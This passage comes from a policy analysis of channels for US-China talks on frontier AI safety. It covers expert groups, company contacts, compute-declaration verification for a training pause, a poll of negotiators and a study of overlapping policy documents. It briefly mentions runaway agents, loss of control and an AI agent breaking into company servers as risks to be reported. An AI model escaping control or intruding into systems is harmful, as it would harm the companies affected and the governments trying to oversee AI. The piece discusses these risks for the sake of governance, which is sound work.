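He suggests finding these outsiders through a public request for comments, as Washington did for the Board of Trade after the May summit. The government would ask which safety efforts would work less well without the other country, what warning signs the latest open models show, and which practices companies already support. This would be cheap and quick. Beijing would also learn a good deal about what worries Americans, though much of that is already public.

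The group would first discuss the incidents and risks each government has observed and what each learned from them. Asia Society expects a full structure of technical and political channels to take at least one to two years, so a small group with one task seems a sensible start.

An expert group would have little protection from quarrels between the leaders. In its 2022 protest over Taiwan, China suspended climate and law enforcement talks as well as military ones, even though specialists in those fields had no part in the dispute. Kimmel also warns that governments sometimes want to talk without acting, perhaps to fill out a summit document or to delay binding rules. Giving the group a small task with a deadline, such as agreeing by March on a list of ten past incidents, would at least make inaction easier to notice.

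### Contact between companies

Siddiqui and colleagues make the most concrete proposal for companies. They suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group for tracing where digital content comes from, admit Chinese companies or set up a separate dialogue with them. Leading American and Chinese developers would take part and would start by working out common ways to label AI-generated images, video and text.

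Both governments want such labels, and companies could work on them without discussing dangerous abilities. But labels have little to do with severe risk. Knowing how to mark a fake photograph would not prepare a company to warn a Chinese rival that an AI agent had broken into its servers.

A group that works more directly on AI safety would need safety staff from frontier developers on both sides. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which the Chinese developer Zhipu signed alongside American companies, are a small precedent. The Frontier Model Forum already passes safety methods between companies, including a filtering method that Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed together to detect requests for help with nuclear weapons.

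Extending this kind of work to China would be difficult while Washington accuses leading Chinese developers of copying American models. American lawyers would probably ask why a company was helping a firm the US government had accused. The company could share methods it has already published, or limit the first contact to exchanging names and telephone numbers for emergencies. That would reduce severe risk more than a joint labeling system would, and would reveal almost nothing.

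### A group with other nuclear or AI powers

There seems to be no detailed public plan for a small group of major powers on frontier AI. The closest is Sun Chenghao's proposal to extend the 2024 US-China nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, so that it includes all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The five would first affirm human control over nuclear launches, then work out which uses of AI to prohibit.

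The proposal's main weakness here is that it covers nuclear command but not commercial models. It also omits India and the EU, which have larger roles in governing civilian AI than in nuclear command. Including them in a dialogue on frontier AI would make sense, but a larger group would find it harder to keep anything confidential.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest more modestly, in the January 2025 version of their study, that governments could raise many of the study's topics in larger forums such as the AI summits. Trump's opposition to global AI rules, which EconoTimes reported in November, makes this harder. He might still accept a small group that exchanged information and made no rules.

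After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said he was "very, very confident" about a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, according to BigGo Finance. Its report does not link the three-way meeting to AI. If it takes place, it would be an opportunity to raise the subject with Russia, which has no known dialogue on frontier AI with the United States or China.

### Talks on verification

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China negotiate a deal to contain the risks of frontier AI. Both governments would declare how much computing power they have and agree to pause AI training by 2029. The two governments would be the members of a channel for this deal, and the declarations would be a natural first task.

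Suppose China declared a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips. American inspectors could compare that figure with known purchases and the building's electricity use. A match would be some evidence that the declaration was honest about that site, but it wouldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether China had left out other sites. Verifying a pause on training would therefore require much closer inspection than verifying a declaration of chips.

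Kimmel, who describes Plan A to criticise it, thinks Beijing may see such a deal as a hidden way to contain China. Asked at the Brookings discussion whether arms control was a suitable framework for now, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was also sceptical: "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines.

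These objections to a treaty in the near future are convincing, but they don't rule out research on how to check one. Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods to be one of the easier areas for rivals to study together. Scientists could begin with a narrow technical problem, such as how to confirm a data centre's declared computing power without seeing the models inside it. If governments later wanted a limit, they would then have tested methods for checking it, which might otherwise take years to develop.

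### Kimmel's poll of negotiators and safety specialists

Two studies offer evidence on what the talks should cover first. Kimmel's poll, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, compared the answers of seven former American officials with those of six people active in unofficial AI safety dialogues. The officials had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden.

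Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress despite the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some topics from the work of Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

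Four topics led when he combined the two scales:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk, which the two governments discussed under Biden.

This ranking hides an important disagreement. The former officials put only nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software above 50% feasibility, and the second is not among the four leading topics. They therefore gave the other three leading topics, including weapons and biosecurity, even odds at best. Those three must rank high because of their value or because the safety specialists were more optimistic.

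The sample is also too small to support fine distinctions. If one former official changed a rating from the minimum of 1 to the maximum of 5, the group's average would rise by almost 0.6 points. The same change by one of the six safety specialists would raise their average by almost 0.7. Kimmel also polled no former Chinese officials, who might have a very different idea of what is feasible.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

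In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 documents from China and 14 from the United States to look for common ground. The 44 documents included laws, standards, executive orders and company papers. Bilingual researchers read each one line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, using an adapted version of a classification from Georgetown University.

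Two of the researchers then independently rated how far the countries' positions overlapped on each subject, and the team resolved any differences between the ratings through discussion. Overlap counted as strong if most of the material showed agreement, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
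|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; attacking them to find flaws; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

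The entry for dangerous abilities shows what "moderate" can mean. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the question was whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it already is with the internet. A Chinese state institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated the topic as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a chemical, even if it could help a skilled person make a weapon in less obvious ways.

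From these results the researchers made four recommendations:

1. The two governments should discuss testing for dangerous abilities and keeping them from non-state actors.
2. Standards bodies should discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, for commercial products only.
3. Industry groups such as C2PA should involve Chinese companies.
4. Unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI systems.

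Dangerous abilities scored only moderate overlap, so the first recommendation does not follow from the ratings alone. Among the risks, agreement was strongest on transparency and reliability, which are mostly matters of ordinary product safety. The researchers acknowledge that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. They also left out topics they considered too sensitive, so their list reflects political judgement as well as the documents.

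The documents are now more than two years old. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Trump's June 2026 order focuses on cyber risks, while the current version of China's safety framework explicitly covers biological misuse and loss of control. The overlap on dangerous abilities could therefore be larger or smaller today, and someone would have to repeat the study to find out.

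### Where the two studies agree

Both studies favour government talks on dangerous AI abilities, especially those that could help non-state actors use biological or chemical weapons. After the New York talks, Bessent similarly wanted protocols on runaway agents and on non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

Some sources also point to using AI for defence. Repairing open-source software was one of the two topics that the former officials cited by Kimmel thought feasible, and Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety. Biden's order called for trials of AI that finds and fixes software flaws, and the Chinese company Tencent wrote about using AI to predict cyberattacks. But anyone who learns of a flaw before others repair it can exploit it. The United States and China could therefore begin with flaws that already have a published repair and study why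 so many users fail to install it.

Some of this agreement arises because Kimmel borrowed topics from the earlier study, though his respondents rated those topics themselves and could have scored them badly. The stronger reason to take the agreement seriously is that the methods have different weaknesses. Official documents show what governments and companies were willing to write, which may differ from what they would negotiate. Former negotiators know how talks fail, but failures over Taiwan or trade may have left them too discouraged to recognise a new opportunity.

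### Practical first steps

The October discussion at Brookings dealt mostly with how to start. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would exchange limited information about incidents of concern before trying to agree on exactly what each must disclose. They could start with information that is already public.

The attack on Hugging Face would suit this approach. American officials could go through the published record and say when they would have warned Beijing if the target had been Chinese, and Chinese officials could say what they would have wanted to know by then. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, and the discussion would help both decide where to set a notification threshold. Repeating the exercise with a Chinese incident would show whether Beijing was willing to discuss its own companies' failures.

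Chan's method lets each government omit whatever embarrasses it. That is acceptable for a first meeting, but a government could share trivial incidents for years while withholding serious ones. The two sides would eventually need rules on what they must report.

Sheehan hoped for an outcome "short of cooperation and more than sort of this unbridled competition". He wanted the November round to make the talks regular and to produce a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan hoped for both and thought them feasible. By early December there was no public sign of either, although two months is a short time to build a crisis channel.

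### Spreading the same experts thinner

New channels would need people, and few are available. The Treasury has only a small staff to coordinate the American side, and CAISI has most of the government's expertise in testing frontier models. Andrew Yao helped found IDAIS and backed the China AI Safety and Development Association. Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a likely partner for American testers, and sat on the Singapore steering committee.

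An expert who joined six of the 12 unofficial dialogues that Concordia AI counts, with two meetings a year in each, would attend 12 meetings a year. If each meeting took a week, including travel and preparation, that would fill almost a quarter of the year. The expert would spend much of that time repeating the same points to the same colleagues, and a safety researcher would have 12 fewer weeks for the research that the dialogues are meant to share.

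This is a good argument against a thirteenth general dialogue among scientists, but a weaker one against most of the missing channels, which would need different people. Security staff who already work at night would handle warnings between companies. Verification research needs specialists in chips and data centres, few of whom attend meetings on AI risk. American officials have also had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers, so the US government has hardly begun to use its own officials for this work.

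Model testers would be under the greatest strain, because both the testing channel and the expert group would need them. The two governments could avoid this by making the testers' channel the expert group's first task. CAISI could then send a single team to one set of meetings, and officials could add verification to the group's work later, with other specialists. Organisers of unofficial dialogues could help by inviting younger researchers in place of some regular participants, even if the first meetings were less productive.
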